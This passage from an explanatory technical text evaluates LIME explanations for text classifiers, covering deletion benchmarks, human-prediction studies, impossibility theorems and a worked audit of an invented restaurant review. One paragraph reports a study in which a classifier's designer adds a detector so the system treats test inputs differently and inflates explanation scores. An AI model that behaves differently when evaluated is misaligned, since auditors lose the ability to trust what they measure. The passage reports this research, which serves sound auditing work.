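The same benchmark shows how much these tests can differ from human judgement. On the film reviews, LIME's ranking matched the words that annotators had marked only slightly better than a random ranking did (0.280 against 0.259, where 1 is perfect). Attention scored 0.417 but did worse than LIME on both deletion tests.

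### LIME against a direct search for the best list

Randomly chosen words are a weak baseline for LIME. A stronger one is to try many lists of words and keep the list whose deletion lowers the probability most. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared LIME with several such searches on BERT classifiers for six datasets. Random search tries random lists and keeps the one with the best score. Parallel local search starts from ten random lists and repeatedly swaps words in and out, keeping a swap only if it improves the score.

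In the main comparison, each search could run the model 1,000 times for each of four list lengths, while LIME had about 1,000 runs in total. With these limits, parallel local search beat LIME by up to 20.8 percentage points on comprehensiveness. The next table gives the fairer comparison, in which every method had 1,000 runs in total. Scores are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Average length | Comp., LIME | Comp., random search | Comp., local search | Suff., LIME | Suff., random search | Suff., local search |
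|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 11 | 52.4 | 55.4 | 56.1 | 2.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| SNLI | 24 | 82.2 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 20.0 | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| BoolQ (short passages) | 120 | 52.0 | 49.5 | 54.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| FEVER | 279 | 33.9 | 29.1 | 25.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| MultiRC | 315 | 39.8 | 32.3 | 28.4 | −5.2 | −6.1 | −5.2 |
| Evidence Inference (shortened) | 482 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 41.9 | −16.1 | −15.3 | −16.2 |

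On comprehensiveness, search scores better than LIME on the short texts but worse on the three longest sets. An 11-word sentence has only about 2,000 possible lists of any length, so 250 tries per list length are enough to find one close to the best. A 300-word text has far too many for that. LIME uses every run to estimate the weights of all the words at once, and the resulting ranking provides the lists of all four lengths. This is one of the few results in which LIME compares better with another method on longer texts than on short ones.

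LIME also used only 996 perturbed documents, about a fifth of the 5,000 it uses by default for text, and the longest texts had nearly half as many tokens as there were samples. Using the default number would probably have improved its ranking. On the shortest texts, Hase and colleagues could try every list, and the best possible comprehensiveness for SST-2 was 56.3, close to LIME's 52.4.

LIME does worse on sufficiency, most of all on SNLI. One likely reason is how it weights its samples. The comprehensiveness test deletes 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, and at the default bandwidth LIME gives samples with that many words missing weights of about 0.99, 0.98, 0.91 and 0.50. The sufficiency test keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, and the corresponding weights are about 0.008, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.50. Samples that resemble most of the sufficiency test's documents therefore have very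 little effect on LIME's regression.

### Why deletion tests suit LIME

Deletion tests evaluate explanations on texts with words missing. This favours LIME over gradients, because LIME is fitted to the model's outputs on such texts, while gradients are computed from the intact text. Direct search has an even larger advantage because it optimises the test score itself. A high comprehensiveness score is therefore good evidence that LIME predicts the effect of deleting words, but much weaker evidence that it predicts the effect of paraphrasing or adding words, or what the model will do on other texts.

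Because of this overlap, a model's odd behavior on broken text, discussed earlier, can also raise LIME's score. If removing a particular word lowers a classifier's confidence only because the remaining sentence is unnatural, LIME gives that word a large weight and scores better on the test as a result.

Hase and colleagues tried to remove this effect by training a second set of classifiers on both ordinary texts and copies with most tokens masked. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average. LIME's comprehensiveness fell by 7 to 16 points (from 52.0 to 36.3 on BoolQ, for example), and the searches' scores fell as well. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made the test easier. But the scores may also have fallen because the second set of classifiers, trained to predict the label from a few surviving words, learned to use redundant evidence. Deleting the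 top words would then matter less even if broken text had caused no odd reactions.

A classifier's designer can also inflate the scores on purpose. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector so that the system can treat the altered texts used in the tests differently from ordinary texts. On Evidence Inference, this raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 and that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, without changing the classifier's F1 score. Random words on the modified system scored about four times as high as LIME on the original one, so comprehensiveness scores from different models can't be used to compare the quality of explanations.

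### Can people predict the output better with LIME?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One classified single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used tabular census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The LIME explanations listed five features, their weights, and the surrogate's intercept.

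In one task, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They studied the same examples again with explanations and predicted the new cases a second time. In the other task, participants saw a case, the model's output for it and an edited version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the edited version before and after seeing an explanation of the original output. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that guessing the correct label gave no advantage.

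| Data | Average accuracy without explanations | Change with LIME | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 62.7% | +1.0 points | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Tabular | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |

LIME helped with the tabular data (p = 0.014), although this was the only significant result among ten combinations of method and data. For text, the interval runs from a loss of almost nine points to a gain of ten. The experiment also doesn't show that LIME helps more with tables than with text, because the difference is 10.3 points, give or take 13.0, if the two groups are treated as independent.

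LIME gives weights only to words in the original sentence, a limit that a study with more participants would still face. In one of the failures, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the output changed to negative. LIME had given all three replaced words weights below 0.04, against an intercept of 0.91, so nothing in the explanation suggested a change. LIME can estimate the effect of removing "human", but it has no weight for "devoid".

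On text, participants rated LIME highest of the five methods for showing why the system made its prediction, with an average of 4.8 out of 7. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that such ratings predict whether an explanation helps.

### Editing a review to change the prediction

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used whole hotel reviews and classifiers that separated genuine reviews from fake ones. People do this only slightly better than chance, while BERT reached 89.8% accuracy. The 173 participants, about 25 in each group, guessed the classifier's output for each review. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident, without changing the experience it described. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence update after each edit. Some groups also saw highlighted words, which updated as they typed, on the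 20 training reviews but not on the 10 test reviews.

The table gives each explanation's effect for the BERT classifier, compared with a group that saw no explanations. The brackets are 95% intervals.

| Explanation | Confidence reduced, training (points) | Confidence reduced, test (points) | Predictions flipped, test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.3 [−6.4, 5.7] | −2.9 [−8.6, 2.8] | −4.4 [−12.5, 3.7] |
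| Integrated Gradients | +6.7 [0.7, 12.6] | +1.0 [−4.6, 6.6] | +1.2 [−6.7, 9.1] |
| Linear imitation of BERT | +11.7 [5.7, 17.7] | +5.0 [−0.7, 10.7] | +7.3 [−0.8, 15.4] |
| Linear imitation plus 40 general cue words | +19.1 [13.3, 25.0] | +14.3 [8.7, 19.9] | +18.7 [10.8, 26.6] |

The linear imitation is a simple model that Arora and colleagues fitted to BERT's predictions on 13,700 other hotel reviews. Its cue words are the 20 with the largest weights for each class. It describes associations that BERT uses across many reviews, which is useful when the test consists of new reviews. LIME explains only one prediction, so a weak result on other reviews does not fairly measure how well it explains that prediction.

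The training result counts more against LIME, because participants could see LIME's weights for the review they were editing, and the estimated benefit was still −0.3 points. With LIME, 67% of the first substitutions changed one of the top 20% of highlighted words, so participants were not ignoring the highlights. But edits to those words lowered the classifier's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by Integrated Gradients or the linear imitation did.

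An explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict what a model will do. In a separate experiment with a logistic regression classifier, Arora and colleagues showed people the model's actual coefficients. These raised the accuracy of participants' guesses by only 2.3 points [−2.1, 6.7], and the drop in the model's confidence that they achieved on test reviews by 2.9 points [−0.2, 6.0]. If people gain so little from the true coefficients of a simple model, a null result for LIME doesn't show that its weights were wrong. Participants could also learn by trying edits and watching the model's confidence change, so LIME could help only if it added to what they learned that way.

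### Guessing the class from three words

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, report a far better result for LIME, but on an easier question. They used convolutional neural networks to classify Amazon reviews by sentiment (367 participants) and scientific abstracts by subject (121 participants). LIME took 5,000 samples for each text, and the network had misclassified half of the texts. Correct answers scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if hesitant, while wrong answers scored −1 and −0.5.

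| Task | Reviews, LIME | Reviews, random words | Abstracts, LIME | Abstracts, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the predicted class from three words | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Pick the better of two networks | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Find the true class when the network is unsure | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

Given three words from LIME, people could usually identify the class that the network had predicted with high confidence. The score was almost as high when the prediction was wrong (0.64 in both datasets), so people were not just recognising the true subject or sentiment. LIME had the highest overall score of the nine methods in this task.

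However, LIME had chosen the words using the same output that participants were trying to identify. Participants did not predict the output for a changed or new text, and a list of words can suggest the right class without indicating how the network would respond to an edit.

In the other two tasks, LIME was not usefully better than random words. In one, participants had to choose the better of two networks, whose F1 scores differed by 0.09 in each dataset, and no explanation method reliably revealed the weaker one on reviews. In the other, which used uncertain predictions, participants saw the predicted class, its probability, three words for it and three words against it, but not the text. One reviewer complained that the handles of some tongs "didn't fit comfortably" and titled the review "OK but not what I wanted". LIME's three words for "positive" were "comfortably", "wanted" and "helps".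 The first two came from complaints but looked like praise without "didn't" and "not".

### Unhelpful or misleading?

When an experiment finds no improvement in people's predictions, it could be that nobody used the explanations, that people learned nothing new from them, or that the explanations helped with some texts and misled people about others. These experiments mostly report averages, which don't show which of these happened.

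None of these studies shows that LIME misled people overall. In the study by Arora and colleagues, both of LIME's test estimates are negative, but both intervals include zero. The intervals do limit how useful LIME could have been. The most favourable value in LIME's interval for confidence is a gain of 2.8 points, well below the 8.7 points at the bottom of the interval for the linear imitation with cue words. The experiment by Hase and Bansal is less informative because its interval for text includes a substantial benefit.

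In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study of uncertain predictions, LIME can't account for most of the errors that people made on texts the network had misclassified. People who saw LIME's words scored −0.45 for reviews and −0.34 for abstracts, which means that they usually chose the wrong class. People who saw random words scored almost as low, at −0.43 and −0.30. In both cases, people also saw the network's wrong prediction and probably followed it.

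Hase and Bansal used single sentences and Arora and colleagues used hotel reviews, but neither experiment varied the length of the texts. No experiment here compares ten-word explanations of short texts with ten-word explanations of long ones.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Predicting a model's behaviour from a LIME explanation may be difficult partly because the explanation reduces the model to one number per word. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain attribution methods can do no better than random guessing for inferring a model's behaviour. The result covers common uses such as describing how the model responds to small changes in its input, finding irrelevant features that it relies on, and advising people how to change an outcome.

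The theorems require a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition neural networks easily satisfy, and an attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output on the explained input and its output on a reference input, such as an empty text. It is linear if its explanation for the sum of two models equals the sum of its explanations for each model. Bilodeau and colleagues give SHAP and Integrated Gradients as examples of methods with both properties.

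With the earlier two-word rules, for example, Shapley values are the same whether both words are needed or either is enough, so a user who knows only those values can't tell whether deleting one word will change the output.

The theorem for complete and linear methods doesn't apply to standard text LIME. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula shows that LIME is linear when it gives every word a weight and uses many samples, but it isn't complete. For the rule that needs both words, LIME's weights at the default bandwidth are 0.63 each and add up to 1.26, while the output rises only from 0 for the empty text to 1 for the full text. The ten-word list that users see isn't linear either, because the choice of words depends on the model.

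Although LIME falls outside the theorem, it can still give different models the same weights, as it does for two of those rules at a very wide bandwidth. The theorem also shows only what can happen, so even with SHAP, predictions based on an explanation of a typical sentiment classifier may be better than chance.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that when a user has a precise question, running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it can work better than a complex attribution method. This applies to LIME as well. For example, to find out whether removing "not" would change a label, a user can remove it and run the classifier once.

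### Testing language models' explanations of themselves

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same standard to explanations that language models write about their own answers. It tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions came from tabular records rewritten as short descriptions, for example of a patient who may have heart disease. The second question in each pair described a similar case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features.

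Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the second question, first without its explanation of the first answer and then with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the predictors' accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is

normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀).

The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations helped with prediction.

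Applying the formula to Hase and Bansal's averages gives LIME about 3% on text, give or take 26, and 38% on tabular data, give or take 30. We can't use these figures to rank LIME against the language models, because the tasks differed and Hase and Bansal's predictors were students, while the others were language models. The margin on text is so wide that the existing experiment settles little. A language model might also make better use of a list of weights than a person who has to remember 16 examples, so a null result with people may not hold for automated predictors.

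Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves were more helpful for predicting what they would do than explanations by other language models that had given the same answer. They attribute this to self-knowledge that an outside explainer lacks. LIME also works from outside, but it runs the explained model thousands of times, so the comparison is not evidence against it. Mayne and colleagues also used short descriptions with a handful of features, not reviews with hundreds of distinct words.

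Mayne and colleagues counted an explanation as highly misleading if it led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For the ten models they list individually, the rate ranged from about 6% to 15%, even though the explanations helped on average. The same count for LIME, on texts of different lengths and with ordinary edits instead of deletions, would show whether its small average effect on text hides explanations that mislead readers.

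## How can one check whether a particular explanation is reliable?

Most experiments measure LIME's average performance, but a user usually has one text and one list of words. A user who can run the classifier on edited copies of the text can use seven checks to judge which parts of the list to trust. The checks test different things, so an explanation can pass several of them and still be misleading.

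Some checks, such as changing the bandwidth or the number of listed words, K, need no new queries to the classifier, because LIME uses these settings only afterwards, when it fits the surrogate. The *lime package* documentation describes a function that takes perturbed documents, outputs and distances as inputs, so a user who saves these can refit the surrogate as often as they like.

The table lists the checks in order of cost, for a ten-word list and a first run of 5,000 samples.

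| Check | New queries | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit at several bandwidths | 0 | Effects that depend on how much text is left | Errors that are the same at every bandwidth |
| Refit with several values of K | 0 | Weights distorted by the omitted words | Words that act together |
| Explain a transparent model on the same text | 0 | Errors due to LIME's settings or the short list | Errors specific to the real classifier |
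| Delete the listed words singly and in pairs | 55 | Two listed words that act together | Unlisted words and larger groups |
| Delete the whole list, then 100 random lists | 101 | A list no better than chance | Wrong order and wrong sizes |
| Measure the fit on fresh perturbed documents | 1,000 | Poor fit at a particular distance from the text | Wrong weights in a surrogate that fits well |
| Repeat the run nine times with new seeds | 45,000 | Sampling noise | Errors that occur in every run |

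### An audit of one review

The following example is invented. A restaurant review has 200 distinct words, and a classifier gives it a probability of 0.85 of being positive. The classifier starts from 0.05 and adds:

- 0.20 if the review contains "recommend";
- 0.20 if it contains "flawless", "impeccable" or both;
- 0.01 for each of 40 other words, such as "cosy" and "wine".

The remaining 157 words have no effect. The auditor doesn't know this rule and can only run the classifier. The figures below follow from the rule and LIME's sampling method, by the same large-sample calculations as in earlier examples.

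At the default settings, LIME lists "recommend" at +0.22, "flawless" and "impeccable" at +0.10 each, and seven of the 40 minor words at +0.03 each. R² is 0.89, which most users would take as a sign of a good explanation.

The auditor starts with the bandwidth and fits all 200 words, so that the short list doesn't affect the result.

| Bandwidth | "recommend" | "flawless" and "impeccable", each | Each minor word |
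|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The weight of "recommend" stays the same, as it should for a word whose effect doesn't depend on the rest of the text. The weights of "flawless" and "impeccable" shrink towards zero as the samples get closer to the full review. This suggests that each word matters only in texts that have lost something else, although the table doesn't show what that is. (Single runs are noisier at the narrow bandwidths, so small movements there mean little.)

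Next, the auditor goes back to the default bandwidth and varies K.

| Words listed (K) | "recommend" | "flawless" and "impeccable", each | Each listed minor word | Share of total weight left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 | none listed | 54% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 44% |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 31% |
| 43 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0% |

The weights fall as the explanation includes more words, because fewer omitted words are left to inflate them. With 10 words (K = 10), the minor words' weights are more than three times their real effects. The fit to all 200 words also shows about 40 words with weights near 0.01, well above the standard error of 0.0017.

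For the transparent control, the auditor writes a function that scores the same review by adding known amounts: a base of 0.05, 0.20 for "recommend", 0.10 each for "flawless" and "impeccable", and 0.01 for each of the 40 minor words. It also gives the full review 0.85. At K = 10, LIME gives "recommend" 0.22, the two adjectives 0.12 each, and each minor word on the list 0.03. The minor words are therefore inflated because the list is short, not because of anything unusual in the classifier. LIME also produces almost the same list for the control as for the real classifier, although the two adjectives interact only in the real classifier.

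Deleting words reveals the difference. Without "flawless", the classifier's output is still 0.85, and the same is true without "impeccable". Without both, it falls to 0.65. For words a and b, the quantity to calculate is

f(x) − f(x without a) − f(x without b) + f(x without both),

which is zero if the two effects simply add up. Here it is 0.85 − 0.85 − 0.85 + 0.65, or −0.20, and it is zero for the other 44 pairs of listed words. If five words had been interchangeable instead of two, this check would have found nothing, because deleting any two would have left three. It also ignores the unlisted words. Checking every pair in the review would take 19,900 queries, or about four times as many as the original run.

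Deleting all ten listed words lowers the output from 0.85 to 0.38, while deleting ten random words lowers it to about 0.82 on average, so the list is clearly better than chance. But the ten weights add up to about 0.65, more than the actual drop of 0.47. The auditor could also swap the seven minor words for seven of the other 33 and get exactly the same drop, so the result isn't evidence that LIME chose the right seven.

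### What a good fit can hide

The auditor then creates 1,000 new documents, 250 at each of four deletion levels, and compares the surrogate's predictions with the classifier's outputs. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error.

| Distinct words deleted | Typical error | R² within the group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.41 |

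All four R² values are below the 0.89 for the original run. As in the 101-word review, the original run's R² partly reflects how well the surrogate tracks the amount of text left. Here, a straight line based only on the number of remaining words would have an R² of about 0.67. Within each group, this number is fixed, so the surrogate has to predict the effect of deleting particular words.

The group with 5% deleted matters most to someone who wants to know what a small edit would do. The errors there are small in absolute terms, but so are the changes in the output, and the surrogate accounts for only 39% of the variation in those changes. One reason is that it predicts a drop of 0.10 whenever "flawless" or "impeccable" is missing, even though the other word is usually still there.

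ELI5's documentation gives two more reasons to distrust a high score. The generated texts may be too easy and uniform, or the similarity measure may give most of them very low weights. Fresh documents from the same generator don't solve the first problem, but grouping them by distance makes it easier to notice.

### Running LIME again

Finally, the auditor repeats the run nine times with different random seeds. "Recommend" is first in all ten lists. "Flawless" and "impeccable" are second and third, in either order, and the other seven are a different selection of minor words each time. On average, two lists share 4.2 of their ten words, although R² is about 0.89 in every run.

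A common measure of this variation is the average rank correlation between pairs of runs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which studies LIME on images of documents, defines consistency over R runs as

(2/(R(R − 1))) Σₐ<ᵦ ρ(ξₐ, ξᵦ),

where ξₐ is the list of all feature weights from run a and ρ is Spearman's correlation. For the restaurant review, the value would be about 0.51, mostly because the 157 words with no effect change places at random. Counting how often each word appears in the ten-word list is more informative for text.

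An auditor who can't make 45,000 queries can imitate new runs with the bootstrap, which means drawing 5,000 documents with replacement from the saved ones and refitting. This estimates the sampling noise well as long as the original run was large compared with the number of words.

These reruns don't show how the explanation would change if the review were slightly different. Researchers have also tested this by changing a few words and running LIME on the edited text. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) repeats Burger and colleagues' criticism that such a test can make LIME look less stable than it is. An auditor should first measure how much the explanation varies from sampling alone, to avoid mistaking that variation for an effect of the edit.

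After these checks, the auditor can tell the user that "recommend" matters more than any other single word, and that deleting it lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.20. Deleting both "flawless" and "impeccable" has the same effect, but deleting only one of them changes nothing. About 40 other words add roughly 0.01 each, together as much as these three. The auditor should not present the last seven words in LIME's list as more important than the other 33, or say that deleting "flawless" would lower the probability by 0.10. The checks only deleted words, so the auditor doesn't know what would happen if "flawless" were replaced with "disappointing".

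### Choosing a remedy

More samples are the obvious response to an unreliable explanation, but they help with only one of the possible causes.

| Problem | Remedy | Queries | Evidence on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list changes between runs | More samples, or stabilised selection | Up to a limit set by the user | Yes for more samples, none for stabilised selection |
| The order of the words is uncertain | Uncertainty intervals | None beyond the run itself | None |
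| Probabilities flatten near 0 or 1 | Log-odds | None with saved outputs | No direct comparison |
| Too many weak words | Sentences or phrases as units | About 2,100 for 15 sentences in one study | Yes, mostly with other methods |
| Words act together | Interaction terms | None for a known pair, thousands for a search | Yes |

Log-odds are the simplest of these. The user converts the saved probabilities to log-odds and refits the surrogate model, but log-odds exaggerate small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1.

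### Deciding how many samples are enough

Worst-case theory is little help in choosing the number of samples. For a version of LIME that keeps or removes each feature with equal probability, the number of samples required for Tan and colleagues' guarantee to hold grows more than sixteenfold with each added feature.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, let the results of the run determine the number instead. Their method, Stabilized-LIME, builds the list one feature at a time with the Lasso. At each step, it takes the two features most strongly correlated with the part of the output that the current list leaves unexplained, and tests whether their order would be the same in a new run. If the test isn't convincing, S-LIME increases the sample size from n to about

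n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

and starts again. Z_α is the threshold for the chosen confidence level, and Z_p is the value that the test produced. At 95% confidence the threshold is 1.64, so if 1,000 samples give a value of 0.84, the method asks for about 3,800.

S-LIME is easy to confuse with s-LIME, the method by Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues that matches the sampling distance to the bandwidth. Their 2022 paper sometimes appears with a capital S too. In their survey, Knab and colleagues list S-LIME as a remedy for instability and s-LIME as a remedy for poor locality and fidelity.

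Zhou and colleagues' experiment most relevant to long texts used a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 hospital measurements, each taken at 24 points in time. This gives 600 inputs, as many as the distinct words in a long article. They explained the prediction for each of two patients 20 times and compared the sets of top features by dividing the number of features two sets share by the number that appear in either.

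| Features compared | Patient 1, LIME | Patient 1, S-LIME | Patient 2, LIME | Patient 2, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Top 5 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The improvement is large, but LIME used 1,000 samples while S-LIME could use up to 100,000. The table doesn't include ordinary LIME at the larger sample size, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the statistical test. The test may mainly save samples in easy cases.

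The paper includes no experiments on text. Zhou and colleagues say that a similar test could stabilise forward selection, but LIME doesn't choose the words in its default ten-word list in sequence, so there are no successive choices to test.

S-LIME also can't rank equally important features, so Zhou and colleagues recommend a maximum sample size. In the restaurant review, the method would reach that maximum while comparing the 40 tied words and then pick some of them anyway.

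*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) tested LIME on sequences of events, not text, and found that its stability tended to be lower on datasets with longer average sequences. The correlation was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost, a model built from decision trees. LIME's stability for one classifier was only moderately correlated with its stability for the other (0.43), so an auditor should rerun LIME on the classifier in question instead of relying on published figures.

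Repeated runs and larger samples also use more energy, and *Green LIME* (2025) argues that the total could be considerable because LIME is so popular.

### Showing the uncertainty

Reporting a range for each weight can be better than trying to get a stable order. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME, which treats the surrogate's errors as random and calculates a 95% credible interval for each weight. With the same samples and sample weights, each interval is centred on LIME's usual weight, so the intervals need no extra queries.

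Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by calculating them from 100 samples and checking how often they contained the weight that LIME gave with 10,000 samples. The intervals contained that weight between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time on two tabular datasets and several classes of images, close to the intended 95%, but the test did not include text.

BayesLIME can also estimate how many more samples a user needs. After S initial samples, the number still needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus W is

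G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/1.96)²) − S,

where s² is the average weighted squared error and π̄ is the average sample weight. (The paper calls W the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the distance from the centre to the edge.) The 4 assumes that a coin toss decides whether to keep each feature. For text LIME's sampling rule, it should be about 6, by the earlier standard-error calculation.

The number of samples required varied widely even within one type of input. For images of the handwritten digit 4, it ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the lowest precision and from 200 to 20,000 at higher ones. A fixed default of 5,000 will therefore be more than some inputs need and too few for others. Slack and colleagues also proposed choosing samples whose outputs the surrogate is least certain about. On one class of photographs, the results settled after a few hundred queries with this method, compared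 with more than 1,000 with random sampling.

In the restaurant review, the intervals would extend about 0.003 on either side, and those of the 40 minor words would largely overlap. A user would see a tie instead of an arbitrary top seven. Halving the intervals would take 20,000 samples and still wouldn't separate the words.

But the weight of "flawless" would also have a narrow interval, around 0.07, in the fit to all 200 words, although deleting the word does not change the classifier's output. The interval describes the uncertainty about the best linear fit, and Slack and colleagues acknowledge that a linear fit may not capture how a strongly non-linear classifier behaves.

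### Explaining sentences instead of words

Using larger units, such as sentences, reduces the number of weights to estimate for a long text. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (*More Than Words*, 2021) compared explanations by sentence and by token for four transformer models on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They used SHAP and Integrated Gradients instead of LIME, but note that the approach would also work for LIME.

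Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on each text and measured how much the top 25% of units (tokens or sentences) overlapped between runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The median overlap was higher for sentences than for tokens in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The difference was 62 to 67 points for film reviews, 25 to 65 for medical abstracts and 12 to 36 for Wikipedia articles. This held only when SHAP removed whole sentences. When they added up token scores to get sentence scores, the results often varied more than those for tokens.

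Using sentences instead of tokens as the units reduced the number of queries only modestly. The method used 2,048 samples plus two for every unit, so 300 tokens required 2,648 samples and 15 sentences required 2,078. The explanations are more stable mainly because about the same number of samples is used to estimate far fewer weights.

However, stable explanations weren't always more consistent between models. When Zafar and colleagues trained the same model twice from different random starting points, sentence explanations agreed better between the two versions than token explanations did for film reviews and medical abstracts, but worse for Wikipedia articles.

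They also tested whether highlights helped people judge the true label of a text.

| Highlights | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Tokens | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 |

For film reviews, people were most accurate with no highlights, and the differences among the three groups were statistically significant (p = 0.001). For Wikipedia articles, people were most accurate with sentence highlights. The paper describes this improvement as significant, but its test doesn't support that (p = 0.19). The task measured how well people judged the text, not how well they understood the model. The ContextCite experiments provide better evidence that sentence units describe a model's behaviour.

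If the restaurant review has 15 sentences, deleting each sentence and each pair of sentences takes only 120 queries. But if "flawless" and "impeccable" are in different sentences, those sentences will be partly redundant as well. If one of them also contains "recommend", the user won't know which word made it important. A reasonable compromise is to find the important sentences first and then test the words within them.

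### Adding the missing interaction

An auditor who has found two words that act together can add a term for the pair to the surrogate, equal to 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. Refitting on the saved outputs needs no new queries. In the restaurant review, a surrogate with all 200 words and this one term fits the outputs exactly. "Flawless" and "impeccable" each get a weight of 0.20, and the pair gets −0.20, so the second word adds nothing when both are present.

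This also removes the sampling noise, since all of it came from the interaction that the linear surrogate couldn't reproduce. The 40 minor words then get a weight of 0.01 in every run, so they are clearly tied. With a real classifier, one term would rarely be enough, and searching for unknown interactions, as ProxySPEX does, takes thousands of new queries.

### When the auditor can't choose the texts

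These checks all assume that the auditor can send edited texts to the classifier. A rejected job applicant or a consumer group may see only the decisions and explanations that a company has already issued. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many of these an outsider would need to detect poor explanations.

In this auditing model, each explanation consists of a region around one case and a simple rule that is supposed to match the classifier's decisions there. The auditor receives randomly chosen cases, along with the classifier's decisions and the explanations for them, and tries to estimate what share of the explanations are wrong too often within their regions. To test an explanation, the auditor therefore needs other cases that happen to fall inside its region.

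If λ is the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region, the auditor needs about 1/λ cases to find even one there. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number needed for a reliable audit grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, whatever method the auditor uses. They also describe a method that succeeds with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ is the error rate above which an explanation counts as bad, ε₁ is the tolerance around that threshold, and ε₂ is the tolerance in the estimated share of bad explanations. With large regions, auditing is feasible.

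In high dimensions, accurate explanations may have to cover tiny regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the classifier assigns the middle sphere to one class and the inner and outer spheres to another. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation within a ball either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one case in a billion.

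These theorems assume numerical data and a classifier that returns only yes or no, so the figures don't apply directly to text LIME. The underlying problem may be even worse for text, because LIME's explanation of a review describes how the classifier treats copies of that review with words missing, and other people's reviews are almost never such copies. An outsider with a million genuine reviews, each with its prediction and LIME explanation, would therefore have almost no reviews close enough to any given one to test its explanation.

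Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, but do not specify what kind. Auditors could carry out the audit of the restaurant review if they were allowed to submit texts they choose. This access would not rule out a system built to detect altered texts, like the one described earlier, so an auditor who suspects deception should also submit edits that read like ordinary reviews.
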